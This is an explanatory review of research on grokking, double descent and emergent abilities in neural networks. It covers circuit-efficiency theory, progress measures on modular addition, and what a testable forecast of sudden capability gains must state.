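# Whether sudden capability gains in AI models can be predicted from how the models train

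## Three kinds of sudden change, and what a forecast of them must state

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn by small corrections. A training procedure shows the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this, often for weeks. The average error usually falls smoothly, but particular abilities often don't improve as smoothly. A network may fail at some kind of problem for most of its training, then quickly start solving nearly every instance. Or several increasingly large models may all fail at a problem that the next larger model solves.

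Researchers have named three kinds of sudden change. In *grokking*, a network becomes accurate on new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples. In *double descent*, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows or trains longer. *Emergent abilities* are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed them. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that all three arise from competition within a network between circuits that memorise answers and circuits that compute the underlying rule. On this view, sudden changes reflect shifts in which of the two prevails. If so, someone who could measure the competition might see a jump coming. Developers would want such warning because harmful abilities may also appear with scale and may be hard to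 anticipate, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out.

### Smooth averages and what lies under them

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Its *pretraining loss* is its average error on this task. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 6.9 if p is 1/1000. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and took about 3·10²³ operations to train.

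A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to past models, that gives the loss as a function of size, data or compute. In its simplest form it is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where C is the compute and a and b are the fitted constants, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Real losses follow such curves closely over several orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict a model's loss before they train it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) stresses that scaling laws generally predict only the loss, not when a model will acquire a specific skill.

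A language model can gain a skill with almost no change in its average loss, because any one skill is a tiny part of what the model does. Suppose that one token in a million of the training text is the answer to a three-digit addition. If a model goes from guessing among a thousand possible answers to giving the right one with certainty, its loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.0000069, which is too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a day is harder to predict than a season.

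A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Testing a series of checkpoints shows how an ability developed during a run. A *random seed* is a number that determines a run's starting weights and the order of its data. The standard way to find out how much of a result was luck is to repeat the run with only the seed changed.

A *circuit* is a part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. A memorising circuit stores training answers one by one, like a lookup table, and fails on new inputs. A generalising circuit computes the rule, so it works on new inputs too. *Weight decay* is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. Huang and colleagues' proposal relies on this effect, because a generalising circuit, once formed, may do the same job with smaller weights than a memorising one.

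### The first reports

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their best-known run, the table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. It trained on half of the equations, and the researchers held back the rest. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000.

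The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For a different table, built from the permutations of five objects, the researchers varied the share of equations used for training. When that share was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%, so removing five points would multiply it by between five and eight. With plentiful data, the delay mostly vanished and the two accuracy curves rose together. Grokking with a long delay therefore occurs only in a fairly narrow range of conditions.

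In these experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most other interventions. Yet Power and colleagues switched it off for the famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin. Anyone who explains grokking by weight decay must therefore also explain what causes it when there is none.

Double descent contradicts the textbook expectation that test error traces a U as a model gains parameters, falling as the model becomes able to capture the pattern and rising as it starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed the U at first, rising to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough freedom to fit every training image and was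 useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The researchers attributed this to larger models having more ways to fit the data perfectly, including smoother fits with smaller coefficients, and to their procedure picking those smoother fits.

They named the pattern, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three more decades, at least to work by Opper.

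In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same shape in modern image classifiers as network width increased, and also over the course of training. They trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on a standard set of small photographs, after giving 15% of the training images randomly chosen wrong labels. Test error peaked at an intermediate width. In a single large network, test error fell during training, rose around the time the network came to fit the training set, then fell again. Wrong labels made the peak stronger, although it also appeared in several settings without them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that scaling studies of language models generally don't show double descent, perhaps because common training practice suppresses it.

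Researchers identify emergent abilities by comparing finished language models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is the usual example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of such sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities.

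CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the definition's core sentence requires neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper's argument depends on both. Read literally, the sentence would cover an ability that grew steadily from nothing. Some authors also call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, a usage that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) documents. Only abilities that appear suddenly and unexpectedly are relevant here, and some researchers doubt how many would still seem to do so under a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

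### Time on one axis, size on another

Power and colleagues plotted accuracy against the steps of a single training run, while Wei and colleagues plotted it against training compute, with a separate model at every point. A theory of how one network changes during training can explain the first graph but not the second. To explain why a 175-billion-weight model can add and a 13-billion-weight model can't, the theory must also cover how a model's size affects those changes.

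Double descent has been the natural place to look for the connection, since it occurs on both axes. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a quantity, *effective model complexity*, that covers them together:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly, meaning with an average training error of at most ε. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and admit they have no principled reason for that value. EMC rises when the network is bigger or trains for longer. They hypothesize that error peaks where EMC roughly equals the number of examples in the training set, so a model can reach and pass the peak through either greater size or longer training. But the hypothesis is about the region where extra complexity may hurt. It doesn't predict when a skill will appear,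 and Nakkiran and colleagues don't specify how wide the region is.

Parameter count may also be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters a trained network effectively uses on new inputs, and found that this number falls as the network grows past the threshold.

Learning speed is another possible link. In many families of language models, every size is trained on the same number of examples. Suppose each model learns addition abruptly at some point in training, and larger models learn it sooner. Only the larger models will have learned it when training ends. A graph of accuracy against size will then show a jump, even though no particular size is special and the small models might have learned addition with more training.

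*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers some evidence for the premise. It reports experiments with ten seeds at each model size, recording when each run first gave the right answer on a simple repetition task. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. At the smallest sizes some seeds never succeeded, while at 160 million and 410 million weights all ten did. The timing also varied between seeds at the same size, so size affects the chance and timing of success but doesn't determine either. These results may not extend to three-digit addition in a model with 175 billion weights, because the task was much simpler and the models were far smaller.

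### What "predictable" can mean

A claim that sudden gains are predictable may be about whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, or how strong it will be. A method that predicts one of these doesn't necessarily predict the others. For example, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) cites earlier work by Notsawo and colleagues that uses early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network will grok, but not when.

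Forecasting whether a sudden gain will happen is harder than it looks, because a model that has failed so far may still succeed later. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on the table for x³ + xy² + y within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of its entries. But the division run had also barely begun to generalise at 100,000 steps. Something similar happened across model sizes on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

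When a jump happens depends on what score counts as arrival, so two forecasts of the same jump can disagree simply because they use different thresholds. Wei and colleagues date GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic to the 13-billion-weight model, where the score first rises above the floor, but that score is only 8%, too low to be useful. Someone who required half of the sums to be right would name a larger model. Experiments on grokking tend to set a stricter threshold. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), for instance, requires at least 98% accuracy on three evaluations in a row, because at high learning rates accuracy can reach that level and then fall back.

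A forecast must also state whether it is made within a run, predicting what a network in training will do later, or across scale, extrapolating from smaller models alone to a larger one that may not exist yet. A forecast within a run can use measurements from inside the network, but it comes after the developer has committed to the run. A forecast across scale could inform the decision to train at all, but the scaling law is of limited help in making one. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

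A forecast of any of these kinds of change is worth testing only if its author issues it before the event. Much of the literature explains jumps that researchers had already seen. CSET points out that researchers devised the partial-credit scores that turned some sudden jumps into smooth curves after the jumps were known. A warning signal can have the same problem if its inventor tunes it on the same runs used to show that it works. The usual remedy is to set the alarm rule first and then test it on training runs with new random seeds.

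A forecast also needs a stated error range. For the division run, "around step 300,000, give or take a factor of three" would span everything from the first signs of generalisation to near-perfect accuracy. Error ranges can be tested across many forecasts. If a method gives 90% intervals, about nine in ten jumps should fall inside them.

The method should also beat a simple baseline. For forecasts within a run, an obvious baseline is the average time of the jump in earlier runs with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also discusses work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who go further and predict the timing of one internal change in language models from the batch size, the length of the text window and the statistics of the text. Their formula gives the same answer for every seed, so a method that claims to forecast individual runs must explain some of the variation between seeds.

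Finally, researchers should test the method on runs without a sudden jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* compares its grokking runs with controls trained without weight decay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested an alarm on 17 fresh runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. An alarm that never went off would have been right on 12 of the 17 runs, or 71%, so accuracy alone would mean little. The paper therefore reports false alarms along with lead time, the interval between the alarm and the jump. Lowering the alarm's threshold gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, while raising it led to late or missed alarms. Lead time alone can make a method look better than it is, because it counts only the jumps that the alarm caught. With only 12 runs that did not grok, one more false alarm raises the false-alarm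 rate by 8 percentage points.

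## Small-network experiments on grokking: how memorising gives way to generalising

The best-understood case of grokking is addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 wraps around to 7. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Researchers can train a network on some of them, test it on the rest, and then work out how the trained network gets its answers. Once they know that, they can go back through the training run and check whether anything inside the network was changing before its test accuracy did.

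### One training run

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the questions, about 3,830, and tested it on the remaining 8,900 or so. As in Power and colleagues' experiments, the input is three arbitrary symbols, which stand for the first number, the second number and an equals sign. The network turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. Four attention heads then bring information about the two numbers together at the equals sign, and a layer of 512 neurons processes it. The output is 113 scores, called *logits*, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and a larger lead over the others means more confidence.

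Each training step used all the training questions, so each step was also an *epoch*, a full pass through the training data. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, with weight decay throughout. Accuracy on the training questions quickly reached 100%, and the network had finished memorising them by about epoch 1,400. Accuracy on the test questions stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%. For the more than 8,000 epochs in between, the two accuracy curves showed no apparent change.

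The delay depended on the size of the training set, much as Power and colleagues had found. With 30 to 50% of the questions in the training set, the network grokked. With 60% or more, it generalised at once. With 10 or 20%, it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network was computing. It had learned to treat each number as a position on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant combining two rotations. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping around. In detail:

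1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the *frequency*, is the number of times the position goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together to get the position of the sum, using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
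3. For every candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle to identify the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network added up the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores the maximum on all of them.

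Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the periodic patterns in its weights or whether they were just a by-product. They split the network's outputs into waves and deleted everything except the five key frequencies and a constant. The loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. When they instead removed the key frequencies from the signals that the neurons send to the output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same algorithm with different frequencies, three or four in each.

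### Growth before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers define *progress measures*, quantities computed from inside a network that change gradually while an ability is forming. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when it uses only the key frequencies, so it falls as the generalising circuit becomes able to answer on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions with the key frequencies removed. Removing them should have little effect on a lookup table, because its outputs are spread over all frequencies. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts answering its training questions with the trigonometric algorithm.

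Nanda and colleagues computed restricted and excluded loss throughout training and found three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network gave the same answers to the training questions throughout this phase, but it increasingly computed them instead of looking them up. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay caused the change. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, that sum dropped sharply, the rest of the lookup table disappeared, and test loss suddenly fell.

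The jump in test accuracy came after the network had learned the rule. On questions outside the training set, the lookup table added wrong scores to those of the generalising circuit. Test accuracy stayed low until the lookup table was weak enough for the right answer to get the highest score. When the researchers restricted the network to its key frequencies, it generalised earlier than the intact network.

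This is good evidence that a sudden gain can have a long and measurable build-up, but it didn't let Nanda and colleagues predict when the gain would come. Runs from all five random seeds finished memorising at about the same time, but their later two phases ended at different times. The researchers say they have no general criterion for how far a progress measure must move before the sudden gain follows.

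### Why the generalising circuit wins

The progress measures show one circuit replacing another but don't explain why that should happen when the network already answers every training question correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer. Training doesn't stop at 100% accuracy, because the loss is never quite zero. The network can always reduce it a little by widening the lead of the right answer, and the simplest way to do that is to make the weights larger. Weight decay pushes the other way. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

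total loss = training loss + (α/2)·P²

Here P is the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay.

A circuit's *efficiency* is its output strength, measured in logits, per unit of weight norm. If two circuits both answer all the training questions correctly, relying more on the more efficient one reduces the weight penalty without changing the training loss. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network has one circuit that generalises and another that only memorises, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but learned more slowly.

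They used a simulation to check that these conditions are enough. It had two ready-made lookup tables, one right on all questions and the other right only on the training questions, and training could only strengthen or weaken each table. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell after a delay. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When they let the simulation learn both tables at the same speed, training and test loss fell together. Because the simulation is so simple, it shows only that the mechanism can produce these curves and doesn't establish that real networks work this way.

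Whether the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit depends on the amount of training data. When an example is added to the training set, the generalising circuit already answers it correctly and doesn't need to change. The memorising circuit almost certainly gets it wrong and must use additional weight to store it. Each new example therefore raises the norm that memorising requires for a given output, while the norm for generalising stays constant. A lookup table needs very little norm to store five examples but a lot to store thousands. The two circuits are equally efficient at a size somewhere in between, called the *critical dataset size*.

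In an example with invented numbers, a circuit has to produce an output of strength 30, and the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to do it. The memorising circuit in this example needs one unit of squared norm for each stored example, so its norm is the square root of the number of stored examples.

| Training examples | Norm for memorising | Efficiency of memorising | Efficiency of generalising | Generalising circuit's share of the output |
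|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 900 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 89% |

The critical dataset size is 900. Doubling the weight decay α doubles the penalty on both the memorising and generalising circuits, so the critical size stays the same. Stronger weight decay may speed up the change from one circuit to the other, but on this theory it shouldn't affect which one the network ends up using.

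The last column comes from a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for circuits with identical outputs on the training data. They assume that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, where the constant κ reflects the network's depth. If κ is below 2, the optimal solution mixes the circuits in proportion to 1/P^(2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the norm each circuit needs. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. At 3,600 examples the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, so its share is one eighth of the generalising circuit's. If κ is 2 or more, the optimal solution uses only the more efficient circuit. The theory doesn't establish which case applies to a real transformer.

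To test the claim about efficiency, the researchers needed networks containing only one kind of circuit. They got pure memorisers by training on random answers, which follow no rule. They got pure generalisers by training on large datasets and keeping the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorisers needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but the generalisers didn't. Results varied a good deal between seeds. The memorisers' norms ranged so widely that some memorisers were more efficient than the generalisers, so the critical dataset size must vary between runs too.

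### Two effects that nobody had reported

The theory implies that a network can also grok in reverse. If a network that has generalised perfectly continues training on a subset smaller than the critical dataset size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. Training should then move weight back to memorising, and test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues named this *ungrokking*. They predicted that accuracy would collapse sharply as the subset shrank past a certain size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

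Both predictions held. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 questions, with ten random seeds for each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to a very low level while training accuracy remained perfect. On subsets of 800 to 1,000 questions, some networks ended at about 70% test accuracy. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks and found ungrokking in many of them. In most, the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

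The other new effect, *semi-grokking*, can occur in networks trained from scratch near the critical dataset size. If training settles on a mixture of evenly matched circuits, test accuracy should rise late and stop partway. This effect was harder to find, because the delay gets far longer as the training set shrinks, and because the critical size varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and one of these reached 83% test accuracy.

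Other networks generalised only partially for a long time, then improved further. One network trained on 1,532 questions reached about 55% test accuracy at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100%. The researchers guess that training eventually found a more efficient generalising circuit. They also expect that many of the six would have generalised fully with more training. This complicates forecasting because a plateau that lasts for millions of epochs may look like the end of learning.

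Huang and colleagues later looked for semi-grokking on the same task. Networks with a hidden size of 64, half the width of those in the earlier experiment, reached middling accuracy with 2,000 to 3,000 examples. This is more data than in Varma and colleagues' experiment, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that smaller networks need more data to grok. But the accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, and an average of 50% could also come from half the seeds generalising fully and the others not at all. Huang and colleagues also plot a training curve for a still narrower network that levels off partway, which is better evidence of semi-grokking.

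Varma and colleagues acknowledge that *critical dataset size* is a simplification. Networks that ungrokked to about 70% had 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas one that semi-grokked from scratch to about 70% had around 2,000. The starting point affects which circuits training finds, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the efficiencies of two fixed circuits. At small dataset sizes, networks that started from a generalising solution also ended with lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, which had evidently not found the best solution available. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) nonetheless reports a similar threshold for modular addition. Networks with less data than the threshold memorised their examples and never generalised, while adding data beyond it cut the time to generalise from 3,500 steps to 500.

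### What the predictions are worth

By 2023, researchers had proposed several explanations of grokking: slow learning of good internal representations, starting weights that were too large, sudden spikes in the loss, and random drift among equally good solutions. They had designed each one to account for a late rise in test accuracy, so accounting for it was weak evidence that the explanation was correct.

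Ungrokking was a harder test because there was no known curve to fit. The theory implied that a network that had learned the rule would lose its ability to generalise when trained further on a smaller training set, and it added two specific claims, about the sharp threshold and about weight decay. The prediction could easily have been wrong, because the network already answered every question in the smaller set correctly and further training might reasonably have been expected to leave it unchanged. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

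Semi-grokking should count as weaker evidence for Varma and colleagues' theory. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking, since it also allows one circuit to take over completely. Finding that none of the 200 runs stopped partway would not have refuted it.

An older result fits Varma and colleagues' account less well. When Nanda and colleagues changed the modulus to 53, networks with the usual weight decay never generalised, while networks with five times as much did. They suggested that a smaller table is easier to memorise, so networks generalise only under stronger weight decay. On Varma and colleagues' account, the strength of weight decay shouldn't determine whether a network ends up memorising or generalising, and the networks with less of it may have been too slow to generalise before training ended. Longer runs could help decide between the two explanations.

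Even if the efficiency account is correct, it predicts only whether a network should eventually generalise, given the critical dataset size, and not at which step. Varma and colleagues say it is still unclear why generalising circuits develop slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as data becomes scarce. Ungrokking is the quicker way to find the critical dataset size, but it requires a network that has already generalised.

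### Limits of the account

Varma and colleagues consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest weakness of their explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation (a training rule that discourages overfitting). Weight decay worked, and so did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. But Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition without it, while the weight norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is also inherently biased towards generalising circuits.

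Modular addition also has an exact rule, which a network either computes or doesn't. The theory depends on this gap, because if there were a range of circuits between pure memorising and pure generalising, test accuracy could improve gradually. Varma and colleagues expect language models to have many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with very different speeds and efficiencies. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was fairly weak and required an unusual training set-up.

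Sudden gains may not require competition with a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition and gave it new random sums at every step, so memorising didn't help. Training and test loss fell together, with no grokking, but they fell in abrupt steps as the network learned successive digits of the answer. When the network had only 700 sums to train on, it did grok. Competition explains the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, but something else made the network learn each digit suddenly. To the extent that language models train on text they haven't seen before, they resemble the network that got new sums at every step.

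These progress measures also depend on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric algorithm through long manual work on a finished network, then used its key frequencies to measure earlier stages of the same run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this as the typical procedure for progress measures. The key frequencies differ between seeds, so nobody watching a new run would know them in advance. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute excluded loss separately for all 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value, but an observer would still have to know beforehand that the solution would consist of waves.

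Even on this task, the form of the solution varies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks much like Nanda and colleagues' often learn a different procedure, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared a transformer with two simpler networks on addition modulo 97, using one seed for each. Five frequencies made up 98.5% of the embedding in the transformer, but only about 75% in the simpler networks. The waves were therefore present in all three networks but would have been harder to pick out in the simpler ones.

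The memorising circuit is even less well understood. Varma and colleagues say they don't know how it works, and when both circuits are present they count whatever the trigonometric algorithm doesn't explain as memorising. They warn that this probably overstates the generalising circuit's contribution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the same change without a separate lookup table. In its account, frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the network already has a noisy version of the final solution before weight decay removes the frequencies that lost. Measuring memorisation by subtraction also requires a known generalising algorithm, which researchers don't have for most abilities of language models.

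## Extending circuit competition to double descent and emergent abilities

Varma and colleagues varied the amount of training data but not the size of the network. An account of emergent abilities has to include network size.

### Patterns that form at different speeds

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) was an early attempt to explain the two phenomena together. It treats a network as a collection of *patterns*, or ways of arriving at an answer, that form at different speeds during training. A heuristic forms first and works on new inputs to a limited extent. An overfitting pattern forms a little later and fits the training examples but fails on new ones. A third pattern forms slowly, generalises well and eventually takes over.

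In their model, pattern i gets a training example right at time t with probability

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at γ_i. α_i sets how steeply it rises, and b_i sets when it rises. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Each pattern also has a score g_i between 0 and 1 for how well it works on new inputs. Test accuracy is an average of the scores of the patterns that succeed in training. If one of them is *preferred*, only its score counts.

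Suppose the overfitting pattern has a score of 0 and fits every training example, while the slow pattern has a score of 1 and eventually fits them all too. Test accuracy rises late but stops at 50% if neither pattern is preferred, and reaches 100% if the slow pattern is preferred. Differences in speed produce the delay, but full generalisation also requires the preference, which is an assumption of the model.

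Davies and colleagues turned grokking into double descent by changing only the ceilings γ of the heuristic and the slow pattern. Double descent needs a good heuristic and a slow pattern that fits only part of the data, whereas grokking needs a poor heuristic and a slow pattern that fits all of it. The model has four adjustable numbers for each pattern and can produce many other curves, so this shows only that a common cause is possible.

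They did find a real heuristic in the grokking experiments. Networks trained on division modulo 97 learn early on that zero divided by anything is zero. That answers about 1% of the questions, and guessing on the rest gets about another 1% right, so test accuracy briefly rises to about 2%. Accuracy on the remaining questions then drops below chance, probably because each answer for a nonzero dividend goes with exactly one divisor. If 5 divided by some number gives 30 in the training set, then 30 is wrong for every held-out question that starts with 5, so a network that merely associates 5 with 30 will do worse than guessing.

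Davies and colleagues also claimed that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. To test this, they trained transformers of many widths on the division task for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss first fell slightly, then rose steeply around the width at which the networks could fit the training set, then fell again. They called this *model-wise grokking*. Each point on their graph is a single network, and they smoothed the curves. The result suggests that model size and training time have similar effects, but it doesn't show how many extra training steps would have the same effect as doubling the width.

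### Two curves and four regimes

Huang and colleagues added model size to the efficiency theory by measuring two quantities on addition modulo 113. They used one-layer transformers and varied their size mainly by changing the *hidden size*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol.

The critical dataset size fell as networks grew. Networks with a hidden size of 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training examples, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. The second quantity, *memorisation capacity*, rose with network size. To measure it, the researchers gave all 12,769 questions random answers and counted how many a network could learn. They gave a + b and b + a the same random answer because real addition has the same symmetry, which a network could use to save space.

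One curve falls and the other rises, so they cross at some size. Together they divide combinations of network size and dataset size into four regimes. In the table, n is the number of training examples, M the memorisation capacity and D the critical dataset size.

| Regime | Condition | Course of training | Example: hidden size, training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | n above M | The network memorises some examples, then generalises partly while training accuracy is still rising | 8, 3,000 |
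| Ungrokking | n below both M and D | The network memorises everything and doesn't generalise | 32, 2,600 |
| Semi-grokking | n below M and close to D | The network memorises everything, then generalises partly | 32, 3,000 |
| Grokking | n between D and M | The network memorises everything, then generalises almost perfectly | 64, 3,000 |

Varma and colleagues coined "ungrokking" for networks that generalise and then lose the ability. Huang and colleagues use the term more loosely, to cover networks that never generalised.

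Progression and grokking can look alike on a graph of test accuracy, but they have different causes. A network in the progression regime is too small to store every answer, so its only remaining way to reduce training error is to learn the rule. Its weight norm rises as it does so. In grokking, the training error is already close to zero, and the norm falls as the more efficient circuit takes over. Progression also appeared in only some of five runs with different random seeds.

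Huang and colleagues inferred which circuit a network was using from its test accuracy, for simplicity, instead of measuring the circuits directly, although Nanda and colleagues had already published a way to find the generalising circuit on this task. Huang and colleagues' critical dataset size is therefore the amount of data at which networks ended up generalising, which may also depend on how long they trained. Varma and colleagues defined it by the weight norms that two circuits need. That definition doesn't imply that the critical dataset size should fall as networks get wider, so the theory doesn't explain the fall that Huang and colleagues observed.

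Outside modular arithmetic, the critical dataset size may not fall as models grow. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* reports the opposite trend in transformers with hidden sizes from 16 to 256, trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Larger networks needed more reviews to reach a given accuracy. The experiment was artificial, since the researchers had to enlarge the starting weights tenfold to get any grokking, and the change from memorising to generalising was gradual. But if the critical dataset size can rise with model size, a bigger network on a fixed dataset could go from generalising back to memorising, and the four regimes would come in a different order.

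### Why accuracy dips at intermediate sizes

When the dataset has fewer examples than at the point where the curves cross, a very small network can't memorise it all and is in the progression regime, where extra size improves test accuracy. A somewhat larger network can memorise everything, and memorising is still more efficient than generalising, so test accuracy collapses. As the network grows further, the critical dataset size falls towards and then below the number of examples, and accuracy recovers through semi-grokking to grokking. Test accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again, which is double descent plotted as accuracy instead of error. With a dataset above the crossing point, networks go straight from progression to grokking without a dip.

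Nakkiran and colleagues didn't specify how wide the troublesome region is. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the dip begins near the model size at which capacity exceeds the dataset's size and ends near the model size at which the critical dataset size falls below the dataset's actual size. Anyone who had measured how capacity and critical dataset size change with model size could therefore estimate the region's width.

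The researchers trained networks with 15 hidden sizes from 4 to 100 on four amounts of data, with 11 seeds for each combination:

- With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rose, fell to zero for hidden sizes from 24 to 40, then partly recovered. No size in the range reached full grokking.
- With 3,000 examples, there was a shallow dip between hidden sizes of 28 and 36.
- With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy improved steadily with size and the dip was gone.

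This is the predicted pattern, but the prediction was based on some of the same results. Huang and colleagues had derived the critical dataset size from the test accuracy of networks with hidden sizes of 32 to 64 trained on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and the recovery on the right of the dip comes largely from those combinations. The smaller networks provided more of the new evidence.

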